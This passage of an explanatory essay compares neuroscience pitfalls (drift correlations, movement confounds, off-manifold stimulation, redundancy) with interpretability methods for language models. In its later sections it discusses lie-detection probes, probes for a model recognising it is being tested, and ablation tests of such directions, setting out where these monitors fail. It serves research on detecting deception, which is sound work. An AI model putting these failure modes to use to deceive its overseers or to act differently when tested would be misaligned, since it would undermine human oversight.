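All the variables together explained 41.2% of the variance. A researcher who had recorded only the task variables would have attributed 17.6% of the variance to the task, although movements could account for all but 2.9 percentage points of that. This doesn't prove that movements caused the rest, because a regression cannot divide up variance that both groups of variables predict. Averaging over trials, the usual way to reduce noise, doesn't solve the problem, because some uninstructed movements happened at the same point in every trial and so their effects remained in the average.

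"Movement" can be the wrong label too. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, used a similar model on 900 units recorded in the visual cortex of two macaques. When the monkeys looked around freely, movements helped predict the activity of 67% of the units. When the monkeys kept their eyes on a central dot, the figure fell to 5%, although they still fidgeted. Most of the apparent movement signal was therefore a response to the image on the retina changing as the eyes moved.

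Some labels survive such controls. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* reports that posture and movement could not fully explain signals about earlier trials in that area of the mouse brain. The influence of movement also varies by area. In recordings of more than 50,000 mouse neurons, video of the animal explained about 18% of the variance in neural activity in the medulla, which helps to control the face, but 10% in the midbrain (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025, *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*).

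### How two drifting signals correlate by chance

A variable that has nothing to do with the animal can also seem to explain its neurons' activity. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study from 2021 in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. The correlations arise because both signals drift. A neuron's recorded rate may rise for an hour because the electrode is shifting, and if the price also rises during that hour, the two will correlate. Standard tests then give far too small a p-value because they assume that each moment is independent of the others.

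The effect on the sample size is easy to calculate for a simple kind of drift. Suppose two unrelated signals, x and y, each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. On each trial, x equals φ₁ times its previous value plus a random change, and y does the same with φ₂. Their correlation r over N trials is roughly the average of the products xₜyₜ. Products k trials apart have a correlation of (φ₁φ₂)ᵏ, and adding these up over all gaps gives

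variance of r ≈ (1/N) · (1 + φ₁φ₂)/(1 − φ₁φ₂)

With independent trials the variance would be 1/N, so the effective number of trials is

N_eff = N · (1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂)

For 200 trials with φ₁ and φ₂ both at 0.95, N_eff is only about 10, and unrelated signals would typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative. In a standard test, any correlation beyond ±0.14 would count as significant, so well over half of unrelated pairs would pass.

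If φ₂ is zero, N_eff equals N, no matter how much the other signal drifts. An experimenter can therefore avoid the problem by choosing a stimulus at random on every trial. At the other extreme, a random walk has φ = 1, and extra trials don't help at all.

Cross-validation doesn't reliably help either. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials. When he held out random trials, the neurons appeared to predict the variable in 100% of the simulated sessions. Holding out blocks of consecutive trials reduced this to 54% for a variable that switched between two states, but only to 92% for one that drifted.

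One of the two remedies he recommends applies when the experimenter generated the variable by a random rule. The analyst can run the rule again to create *simulated sessions*, refit the decoder to each, and check whether the real sequence is easier to decode than the simulated ones. The neural data stay the same, so their drift affects every comparison equally. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* uses this test to find where in the brain mice represent their expectations about the next stimulus. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) extends the approach to experiments where the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier.

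The other remedy, *session permutation*, works for variables the experimenter doesn't control, such as running speed. The analyst pairs the neural data from each session with the behaviour from another and checks whether the true pairing gives better predictions. This needs at least five sessions, and a third factor can still produce a false link. For example, the recordings and the animal's performance may both deteriorate from day to day.

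### Neurons that seemed to represent value

Drift may have produced a well-known finding. Many studies had reported that 12–40% of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent the value of one particular action, meaning the reward the animal expects from it. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated an animal learning to choose between two actions and then looked for its action values in recordings that had nothing to do with the simulation. By the standard criterion, a significant relation to exactly one of the two values, they found "action-value neurons" everywhere:

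| Neurons | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that do represent a value | 42% |
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |

Chance should have given about 10%. A reanalysis of real recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, then compared each neuron's fit to the values from its own session with its fit to the values from other sessions. The share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, when about 2% would pass by chance. This seriously weakens the original evidence, but it does not prove that the striatum has no such neurons, because in simulations the stricter test found only 29% of the neurons that did represent a value.

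Their second objection concerns neurons that are involved in the task. Some animals may learn which action to prefer without ever calculating what each is worth. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a learner, with neurons that represented only the probability of choosing action 1. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing action 1 rises with the difference between the two values, so these neurons correlate with both. But the data are noisy, and often only one correlation reaches significance, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the neuron correlates with only one value.

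Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) defend the original view in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice is enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. This is better evidence about causes because the experimenters controlled the stimulation, but the action-value label still depends on values estimated by fitting a learning model to the mice's choices.

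### Why tokens are not independent samples

The tokens in a document have much the same relation to one another as the moments in a recording. They share a topic, an author and a format, and Lubana and colleagues found that earlier activations predict much of the current one. Labels such as "deceptive" often apply to a whole document as well. If each document supplies m tokens, and ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same document, a standard correction for N tokens in total is

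N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Two hundred documents of 500 tokens each contain 100,000 tokens. If ρ is 0.1, these are equivalent to about 2,000 independent tokens, and if ρ is 0.5, to about 400.

Splitting tokens at random into training and test sets is particularly risky. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate the average activations of 200 documents according to any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. It may then do well on the test tokens only because it was trained on other tokens from the same documents. The researcher should therefore hold out whole documents, and keep together any that share a source, template or base question. To claim that a probe works on new formats, the researcher has to hold out whole formats.

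Simulated sessions can be used directly to test a probe if the researcher decided at random which prompts would get a deceptive instruction. The researcher can reassign the labels by the same rule, retrain the probe each time and compare its accuracy with that of the original. If the labels came with the texts, there is no rule to rerun. Even if the original is clearly more accurate, that shows only that the instruction changed the activations. The probe might be detecting the instruction itself, whether or not the model lied.

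### Early warnings about probes

Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does nearly as well on these labels as on parts of speech may just be memorising words. This is a good check on overly flexible probes, but it can't detect a confound such as prompt length, because a simple probe that relies on length will fail on random labels and so pass the check.

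Other researchers hoped to avoid labels altogether. In contrast-consistent search, the researcher completes each question once with "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions scores p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

A probe for truth would achieve zero loss by giving 1 to the true version and 0 to the false one, but so would many other probes. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and the other half with "shed". A probe could give "yes" a score of 1 after "banana" and 0 after "shed", and do the reverse for "no". Its loss would also be zero, but it would contain no information about truth. Farquhar and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and found that such methods did pick up whatever was most prominent in the activations, including irrelevant words. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites both papers as precedents for its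 warning about truth probes.

### Changing the topic, the wording or the kind of lie

Recent tests of probes for lying vary greatly in how different the test data are from the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest answers and lies about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. It reports an AUROC of 1.000, which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template used to write the lies. Testing on other subjects can't rule this out, because the lies in every subject came from the same template.

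*Did you lie?* (2026) varied the wording instead. Its probe reads a model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. Across models, the median balanced accuracy was 0.82 with the original question and 0.79 with each of two versions that asked about honesty or truthfulness. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one particular wording. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each question, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on one wording works on another.

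Probes do much worse when the kind of lie changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scored an almost perfect 0.95 or more on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes trained on one of five basic types of truth worked well on the other four. But these probes failed to detect sycophantic lies and "expectation-inverted" lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored only about 0.28 on the basic types, which means it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order.

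A score so far below chance means that the probe is reading something related to truth, but with the sign reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* explains one way this can happen. When a model answers a yes-or-no question honestly and correctly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained on such cases could be reading either. When the model lies, the two are opposites, so a probe that reads the planned answer and scores 0.9 for truth on honest answers could score about 0.1 on lies. In the paper's experiments, probes trained on honest answers read the true answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later layers.

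The paper also tests whether probes confuse a lie with an instruction to lie. The researchers inserted responses that stated no answer, so none of them could be a lie. Probes could still distinguish models given the honest instruction from models given the deceptive one. A high score for separating the two instructions therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

Role-play raises a similar problem, since an actor who says something false in character is not obviously lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight published linear probes on personas that contradict the facts, and attributes the differences between the probes mainly to what was in their training data. One probe, trained on plain factual statements, can perform poorly when the same model is in a chat. The paper also notes that some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained on lies, which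 is a narrower label.

### Is the model recognising a test or a format?

Probes for test awareness usually train on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Suppose a probe's score rises by a when the prompt is a test and by b when it has a benchmark's format:

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Test | a + b | a |
| Ordinary use | b | 0 |

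The usual training data contain only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so they give a + b but not a or b separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) fills in all four cells. This is the right design, although the casual cells may not isolate purpose well. The casual tests are opening turns from a dialogue dataset and the casual ordinary prompts come from real users, so the two could differ in style, and a model might not recognise the casual tests as tests.

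Another remedy is to write matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, once as a request for help and once as a test. The two prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, and the paper says the probe is unlikely to capture anything unrelated. That seems right for length, the confound in the earlier example of a "being tested" direction. But if the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark or a test, the probe could be detecting those words. A fairer check would be whether it responds to tests that contain no such words.

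### Labels based on the strongest examples

SAE latents have a labelling problem of their own, because researchers don't choose their meanings in advance. If a language model describes a latent from only its strongest examples, the description can be too narrow. Suppose a latent responds to infectious diseases in general, but the strongest tenth of its activations are all on the word "malaria". The label "malaria" would get a perfect score on a test that used only strong examples and random inactive text. On a test that sampled evenly from weak to strong activations, it would match only 10% of the activating examples. Even if it matched none of the inactive ones, its balanced accuracy would be 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

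This matters for safety audits because most of a latent's activations may be weak. A latent labelled "strategic manipulation" might activate strongly on scheming but weakly on any negotiation, so an auditor who saw a weak activation could easily mistake ordinary negotiation for scheming.

Newer methods sample a latent's whole activation range. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) showed a language model 40 examples per latent, four from each tenth of the range, and found that descriptions held up better at weak activations for transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, than for SAEs. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) instead gives a language model four texts that activate a latent about equally strongly and one that does not activate it, and has the model pick the odd one out. Repeating the test at different activation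 strengths shows whether a latent that is coherent at the top of its range is also coherent lower down.

A label can also be too broad, and random text where the latent is inactive rarely reveals this. If a latent responds only to tropical diseases, the label "diseases" will seem fine until the test includes a text about measles. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder examples, where the latent is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. It also uses separate articles for writing descriptions and for testing them, and has two language models test each other's descriptions.

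Labels that come from a prediction task can also be wrong because a latent can help predict something without responding to it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that helps predict whether a historical figure is male. It responds to references to women, so the figure is more likely to be a man when the latent is inactive. Other latents predicted a label well but seemed unrelated to its meaning.

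### What if the model represents the cue?

One objection is that a cue correlated with the label may be how the model represents the labelled concept. A model can recognise a test only from evidence such as its format, so a direction for benchmark format may be how it represents tests. *Rift* similarly argues that a signature of its template across several subjects is not trivial, because the template is how the experiment defines deception. The objection also applies to brains. Wang and colleagues note that animals may move slightly towards the option they will choose while still weighing the evidence. Removing all the neural activity that movements predict could then remove part of the decision.

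This is a fair objection to treating every correlated cue as a mistake, but it doesn't justify the broader label. If the model combines several cues into a judgement that it is being tested, the direction should respond to a test written as a casual chat, but not when a student pastes in a multiple-choice question and asks for help. If it responds only to the format, researchers should call it a format direction. It could still be useful for monitoring, but only as long as tests look like benchmarks.

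Training on more varied data can help to find a direction that fits the broader label. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study did well on all of them, so they must share some direction. But once a probe has trained on every available kind of lie, researchers have no new kind left to test it on. They would also have to intervene on the direction to learn whether it affects the model's behavior.

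## Does intervening on a component settle whether the system uses it?

Intervening on a component is the most direct way to test whether a system uses it, because changing a component that merely accompanies the variable driving behaviour should not affect behaviour. But the result doesn't always settle the question. An intervention can change behaviour by forcing the system into a state it never enters by itself, and removing a component the system uses can have no visible effect because another part takes over.

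Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) point out in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* that causal evidence comes from randomising a variable, whatever equipment is used. An experimenter who plays sounds at random times and records from auditory cortex learns that the sounds cause the activity, without manipulating any neurons. If the experimenter instead stimulates brain area A at random and sees changes in area B and in behaviour, this shows that A affects both, but the link between B and the behaviour is still only a correlation. Likewise, if steering layer 10 of a language model changes both the output and a probe's reading at layer 20, that is evidence about layer 10, but the output may not depend on whatever the probe reads.

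### Rewarding monkeys for unnatural activity

In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter writes the rule that turns neural activity into cursor movement. The experimenter therefore knows exactly which activity would succeed, and can reward an animal for activity it doesn't normally produce.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, did this with two monkeys and 85–91 units in motor cortex, where a unit is the spikes detected on one electrode. At the start of each day they found the ten-dimensional space that captured how the units varied together, which they call the intrinsic manifold. In simplified form, their rule had two steps:

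**z** = L**r**

cursor velocity = K**z**

Here **r** is the list of firing rates and **z** lists the strengths of the ten patterns. A *within-manifold* change altered how the patterns moved the cursor (K). An *outside-manifold* change altered how the units contributed to the patterns (L).

Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, and the cursor's upward speed is A + B. If the rule changes to −(A + B), the monkey has to lower their activity, instead of raising it, to move the cursor up. If the rule changes to A − B, its usual activity no longer moves the cursor. The real changes were milder, and Sadtler and colleagues chose them so that both kinds hurt performance equally at first.

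The monkeys regained good control in the 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, but performance stayed poor in the 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes. When the experimenters restored the original rule, performance dipped briefly only after within-manifold changes, which suggests that the monkeys had learned the new rule only in those sessions. Both kinds of change required similar shifts in the tuning of individual units, and the new rules lay at similar angles to the old ones, so the outside-manifold changes were not simply bigger.

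This is very good evidence that the patterns reflect more than the simplicity of the task. If the activity had been low-dimensional only because the task demanded nothing else, the monkeys should have been able to leave the manifold once they had a reason to. The number of dimensions is less certain. Estimates varied from 4 to 16 between days, and Sadtler and colleagues used 10 throughout for consistency. They also tested each new rule for only 400 or 600 trials, and they suggest that practice over several days might help with outside-manifold changes.

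In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the order in which patterns occur. Monkeys saw their own neural activity as a moving cursor and had to move it along its usual path, or backwards or sideways, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025). Even after long practice, they could hardly deviate from the usual sequences. Pecchia's *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity* reports that the monkeys had visual feedback and were rewarded for success, and that the team concluded the sequences are obligatory over one to two hours.

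The backward condition is a clever control because a reversed path visits the same states, is just as smooth, and has the same correlations between neurons. These properties therefore cannot explain why one direction is easy and the other nearly impossible. Surrogate data that match only the covariances have no preferred direction in time, so they leave out the property this experiment tests.

The result still doesn't show where the order comes from. The team attributes it to the wiring of the neural circuit, but a sequence that arrives from another brain area would also be hard to reverse. In the commentary *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) concludes that the dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes.

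### Stimulating neurons along a line

These experiments changed only the monkeys' task, whereas Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) manipulated neural activity directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. A line attractor is a row of stable states. Activity can rest at any point along the row, so the point where it rests could store a quantity such as the intensity of an emotion. Earlier work had fitted a line attractor to the activity of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice during fights, but a slowly rising input from elsewhere could have produced the same pattern.

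Mice cannot fight with their heads fixed under a microscope, so Vinograd and colleagues had them watch other mice fight. They fitted a model with a slow dimension, which ran along the proposed line, and a fast dimension at right angles to it. Then they removed the other mice and used light to activate five neurons at a time for two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

The model makes a definite prediction. If each pulse adds 1 unit of activity, and activity decays with time constant τ, the level just after the third pulse is

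1 + e^(−20/τ) + e^(−40/τ)

With τ at 100 seconds, within the range Vinograd and colleagues observed for the slow dimension, the first three levels are 1, 1.8 and 2.5. With τ at 5 seconds, every level is about 1. In eight mice, stimulating neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension produced rising levels. The rise levelled off after the third pulse, sooner than the formula implies, and Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line has a limited length.

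In seven mice, stimulating neurons from the fast dimension pushed activity off the line, and it soon returned to roughly where it had started. When the researchers first moved activity up the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position. This result is the most informative, because activity that simply decayed would have returned to its original baseline. Stimulating random neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move activity along either one.

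Other neurons in the slow group, more than 50 micrometres from any target, also showed the staircase, so the persistence extended beyond the stimulated cells. The region therefore probably helps to maintain the line itself. The stimulated neurons fired about as strongly as they had while the mouse watched a fight.

The title's claim that the line is "encoding an affective state" needs further evidence. Stimulation didn't visibly change what the mice did. Earlier studies had provoked aggression by reactivating neurons that respond to watching fights, but they used a small sample of neurons that may not have included those on the line. Among the eight mice, those with stronger connections within the slow group had a more slowly decaying line (r² = 0.87), and earlier work in freely moving mice had linked a more stable line to greater aggressiveness. Vinograd and colleagues link connection strength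 to aggressiveness "by transitivity", but two correlations don't guarantee a third. In a later review from the same group, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) say only that such lines may encode the intensity and duration of these states.

### States the system never visits

Jazayeri and Afraz use a clock to explain why stimulation should keep neurons near their natural activity. Moving a clock's atoms at random would reveal little about how it works, whereas turning a whole cogwheel keeps the wheel's atoms in place relative to one another and shows what the wheel drives. They argue that the equivalent in the brain is a perturbation that stays on the manifold of naturally occurring activity.

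Random perturbations mostly miss that manifold. A random direction among N neurons has a projection of about √(d/N) onto a d-dimensional space. With 832 neurons and ten dimensions this is 0.11, so only about 1% of the squared length of the push lies within the natural range. What a result means depends on where the push went:

| Perturbation | Behaviour changes as the recordings predict | Behaviour doesn't change |
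|---|---|---|
| Within the natural range | These neurons contain what drives the behaviour, though perhaps not all of them matter | The activity is a by-product, or other neurons must change too |
| Outside it | The same, and the unnatural part of the push probably doesn't matter | Almost nothing follows |

We can conclude little from the bottom-right result because the behaviour may depend on the recorded neurons without responding to a pattern they never produce. Off-manifold pushes can also cause strange effects. When researchers stimulated single cone cells in people's eyes, more finely than natural light does, some people saw colours they had never seen. Jazayeri and Afraz remark that if the study of colour vision had begun this way, researchers might have missed the basic fact that it relies on three types of cone.

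An unnatural push is a problem mainly when no theory predicts its effect. The fast-dimension test in the hypothalamus deliberately pushed activity off the line, but it was still informative because the attractor hypothesis predicted where the activity would go next.

An intervention can also produce activity that looks natural in the neurons under study but is unnatural for the brain as a whole, since the other neurons haven't changed to match. In the brain-computer interface study *Constraints on neural redundancy*, monkeys moved a cursor with activity in motor cortex. The part of that activity that didn't affect the cursor was coupled to the part that did, even though many patterns moved the cursor identically and the monkeys could in principle have varied the first part freely. An experimenter who changed one part and held the other still would create a combination the animal rarely produces.

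Activity "outside the natural range" can also be either a new pattern or an existing pattern at unusual strength. McKenzie (2026) separates the two in *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement*. Suppose natural activity lies on a circle of radius 5 in the plane of neurons 1 and 2, and a perturbation moves it from (5, 0, 0) to (7, 1, 2). The displacement is (2, 1, 2), with a squared length of 9. Movement along the circle accounts for 1/9 of that, strengthening of the existing pattern for 4/9, and movement in a new direction for 4/9.

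McKenzie mainly warns that one usually can't tell from a displaced state alone where it began, so the split depends on a guess about the starting point. AI researchers don't have to guess, because they apply the push themselves and know the state before it, but they still have to estimate the shape of the natural range.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Interventions on a language model are exact. A researcher can change one direction at one layer on one token, leave everything else at that layer alone, and repeat the run thousands of times. For a direction **v** of length 1, the three usual interventions are:

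| Method | New activation | What a selective effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | **x** − (**v**·**x** − m)**v** | The behaviour needs the variation along **v** |
| Patching | **x** + (**v**·**x**′ − **v**·**x**)**v** | Changing the value along **v** is enough to change the behaviour accordingly |
| Steering | **x** + α**v** | A push of size α along **v** is enough to change the behaviour |

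In ablation, m is the value that replaces the original, usually zero or the average. In patching, **x**′ is the activation from a second input. For example, a researcher might run a model on a sentence about Paris, replace the value along **v** with the value from a sentence about Rome, and check whether the model now answers "Italy".

All three are evidence about use, the highest of the four levels of claim, but each supports only a narrow version of it. Steering alone doesn't show that the model moves along **v** in ordinary operation, or that **v** is named correctly.

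Each intervention needs to be compared with changes of the same size along random directions. Those directions should be matched to the covariance of real activations, as in Lee and Heimersheim's tests. For ablation, deleting the random directions should also remove about as much variance as deleting the component. Otherwise the researcher may only have shown that deleting a lot of activity does more damage than deleting a little.

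Testing a range of intervention strengths is just as important. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds a push of length 30 at right angles to it. Most current models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it, so its original contents shrink to 10/√1000, or about a third, of their former size. Behaviour would probably change whichever way the push pointed.

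A component can also matter less than steering suggests if it naturally varies little. If steering by 20 units along a direction lowers a model's refusal rate by 40 percentage points, but activations normally vary by only about 1 unit along it, ordinary variation changes the refusal rate by about 2 points, assuming the effect is proportional. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (2017) proposes that neuroscientists reserve the term "neural code" for features carrying stimulus information that the animal also uses in its choice, and that they combine the analysis of such features with interventions. For a "being tested" direction, researchers would check whether natural differences along it predict differences in behaviour among prompts that are all tests. They would then check whether steering by the same amounts produces those differences.

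Tests of unrelated behaviour show whether an effect is selective. Jazayeri and Afraz describe a study of rats that judged sounds, in which disturbing the auditory cortex as a whole made the rats generally worse at the task. Stimulating only the neurons that connect it to the striatum was much more informative, because it shifted the rats' choices in the direction the neurons' preferred frequencies predicted. Similarly, a steering direction may reduce lying only because it makes a model's answers vague, so researchers should also measure the model's accuracy, fluency and performance on tasks where honesty isn't at issue.

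The last control is to check whether the changed activation resembles real ones. Checking each unit separately isn't enough, because values that are ordinary on their own can be very unusual together. For example, if two units have a correlation of 0.98, it is unremarkable for either to be one standard deviation from its average. But if one is above and the other below, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, puts the pair 10 standard deviations from the average. If both were above, the distance would be about 1.

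Even this distance can fail when the natural range is curved. The average of points spread evenly around a circle is its centre, which has a distance of zero although no point on the circle is there. Replacing a weekday's activation with the average of all seven has this problem. Gupta and colleagues found that sentences ambiguous between two days move the activation towards the centre, so the ablated model may behave as if it were unsure of the day, which is different from having no information about days.

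In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) show how easily an intervention can move activations outside their natural range. To find out whether the activations of Llama 3.1 8B have attractors across layers, they laid a grid over the plane of the first two principal components and moved the activation at a chosen layer to each grid point in turn. They report self-correcting paths, with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers.

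But each grid point keeps only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions and sets the rest to their average, which removes most of what the particular text contributed. The average also covers all layers, and activations grow from layer to layer, so the resulting state is probably also an unusual size for a lower layer. A return from such a state may be weak evidence of how the model handles small, natural disturbances.

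A fairer test would shift the activation by the difference between two real texts' activations at the same layer, then measure its distance from the undisturbed path at each later layer. If those layers added the same vectors as they would have without the shift, the distance would stay constant, so a shrinking distance would be evidence of correction. The paths could look close in a plot even without correction, because later layers add much larger vectors that make any early difference look small.

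### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Patching can produce exactly the predicted output without acting on the variable the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The illusion requires a *disconnected* part of the activation, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a *dormant* part, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

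A network with one input and three units is enough to produce it. For an input of x, let

**h** = (x, 0, x) and output = 2h₂ + h₃

Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 has a strong connection to the output but is always zero. Only unit 3 contributes to the output, which equals x.

Now patch along the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve unit 3 at all. The original input is 1 and the second input is 5:

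| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference | 4 | 0 | 4 | |
| Part of the difference along **v** | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Input 1 after patching | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched network gives 5, as if its input had been 5. This happens because the patch transferred information about which input to imitate from unit 1 to unit 2, which the network never uses. A researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that **v** stores the input.

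The match is unsurprising when a researcher searches for the best direction. If the weight on unit 2 is w, a direction at angle θ between units 1 and 2 changes the output by 2w sin 2θ. A match requires a change of 4, so some direction matches exactly whenever w is at least 2.

Several of the controls would expose the problem. Patching unit 1 alone or unit 2 alone does nothing. Ablating both leaves the ordinary output unchanged, whereas setting unit 3 to zero removes it. The patched activation is also unnatural, because unit 2 is no longer zero and units 1 and 3 no longer agree. Comparing **v** with random directions wouldn't help, since most of them would have a smaller effect.

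In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the technical definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also argued that the examples found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection matters if the definition is used as an automatic test, because a direction can have a part that later layers ignore and still be a good description of what the model stores.

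The disagreement is limited, because Makelov and colleagues say their result doesn't make patching unfit for interpretability. They also examine what further evidence would show that a subspace is faithful to the model. Researchers still dispute how often the illusion occurs in practice, but the three-unit network shows that a correct output after patching can't rule it out. Editing benchmarks call for the same caution, because partly random SAEs sometimes scored as well on them as trained ones.

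### When the translation does the computing

Some researchers use causal abstraction to test more than the effect of one direction. They propose an algorithm, such as "read the day, convert it to a number, add", and look for a mapping between its variables and the model's activations. In both, they then replace a variable's value on one input with its value on another, and count how often the algorithm and the model give the same output.

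Whether intervening settles the question depends heavily on which translations between the network and an algorithm are allowed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) as evidence that causal abstraction can produce explanations for random networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm. In an experiment, they obtained perfect agreement between an algorithm and randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task.

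This is possible because an unrestricted translation can do the computation itself. It can take the activations from the two inputs, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. This only requires that the network keep different inputs distinct and have some activation that leads to each answer, and a random network can meet both conditions.

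The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations of the activation space. That makes agreement harder to get, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which may itself be in dispute. Running the same search on a randomised network is a useful check, as it is for probes. But even if agreement is much lower there, another algorithm might fit the trained model equally well.

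### Removing a part that has a substitute

Ablation has the opposite weakness to the patching illusion, because a system can use a component and still perform normally without it. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment in which researchers silenced the premotor cortex on one side of the brain in mice, and the activity that prepares a movement remained just as selective. Silencing both sides strongly disrupted this activity, even when the researchers accounted for the larger volume of silenced tissue. The two sides were closely connected, and one could compensate for the other.

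*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem in language models, where researchers call it the hydra effect. When they ablate one component, redundant pathways can compensate. The paper calls this overdetermination, meaning several causes are each sufficient for the same result, and suggests more targeted interventions as a remedy.

The right intervention depends on the kind of redundancy. Suppose a model's output is a + b, and a later layer computes b as 10 − a. Normally a is 6 and b is 4, so the output is 10. If a researcher sets a to zero, b rises to 10 and the output doesn't change. If the researcher also holds b at 4, the output falls to 4, and the drop of 6 is what a normally contributes.

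Holding one component fixed while removing another doesn't help if both are already active and either is enough to produce the behavior. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever at least one of two units is on, and a harmful request turns on both. If a researcher removes only one, the model still refuses, whether or not the other is held fixed, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the model uses neither. The researcher has to remove both together to see the effect. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and more than two components may substitute for one another, so the researcher needs some idea of which components to group.

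Patching in the other direction can help to find them. The researcher starts from a harmless request, for which both units are off, and turns on one unit at a time. Each causes a refusal by itself. This shows that either unit is sufficient, provided the change stays within the range seen on real harmful requests. Outside that range, even a dormant unit could cause a refusal if pushed hard enough.

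Redundancy makes negative results in safety tests hard to interpret. If a developer removes a "being tested" direction and the model behaves the same, the model may not use its awareness of the test, or it may have the same information along another direction. To check for the second possibility, the developer could train new probes on the ablated model, at the changed layer and later ones. If a probe can still distinguish tests from ordinary use, the ablation didn't remove the information, and the unchanged behaviour is little evidence that the model doesn't use it.
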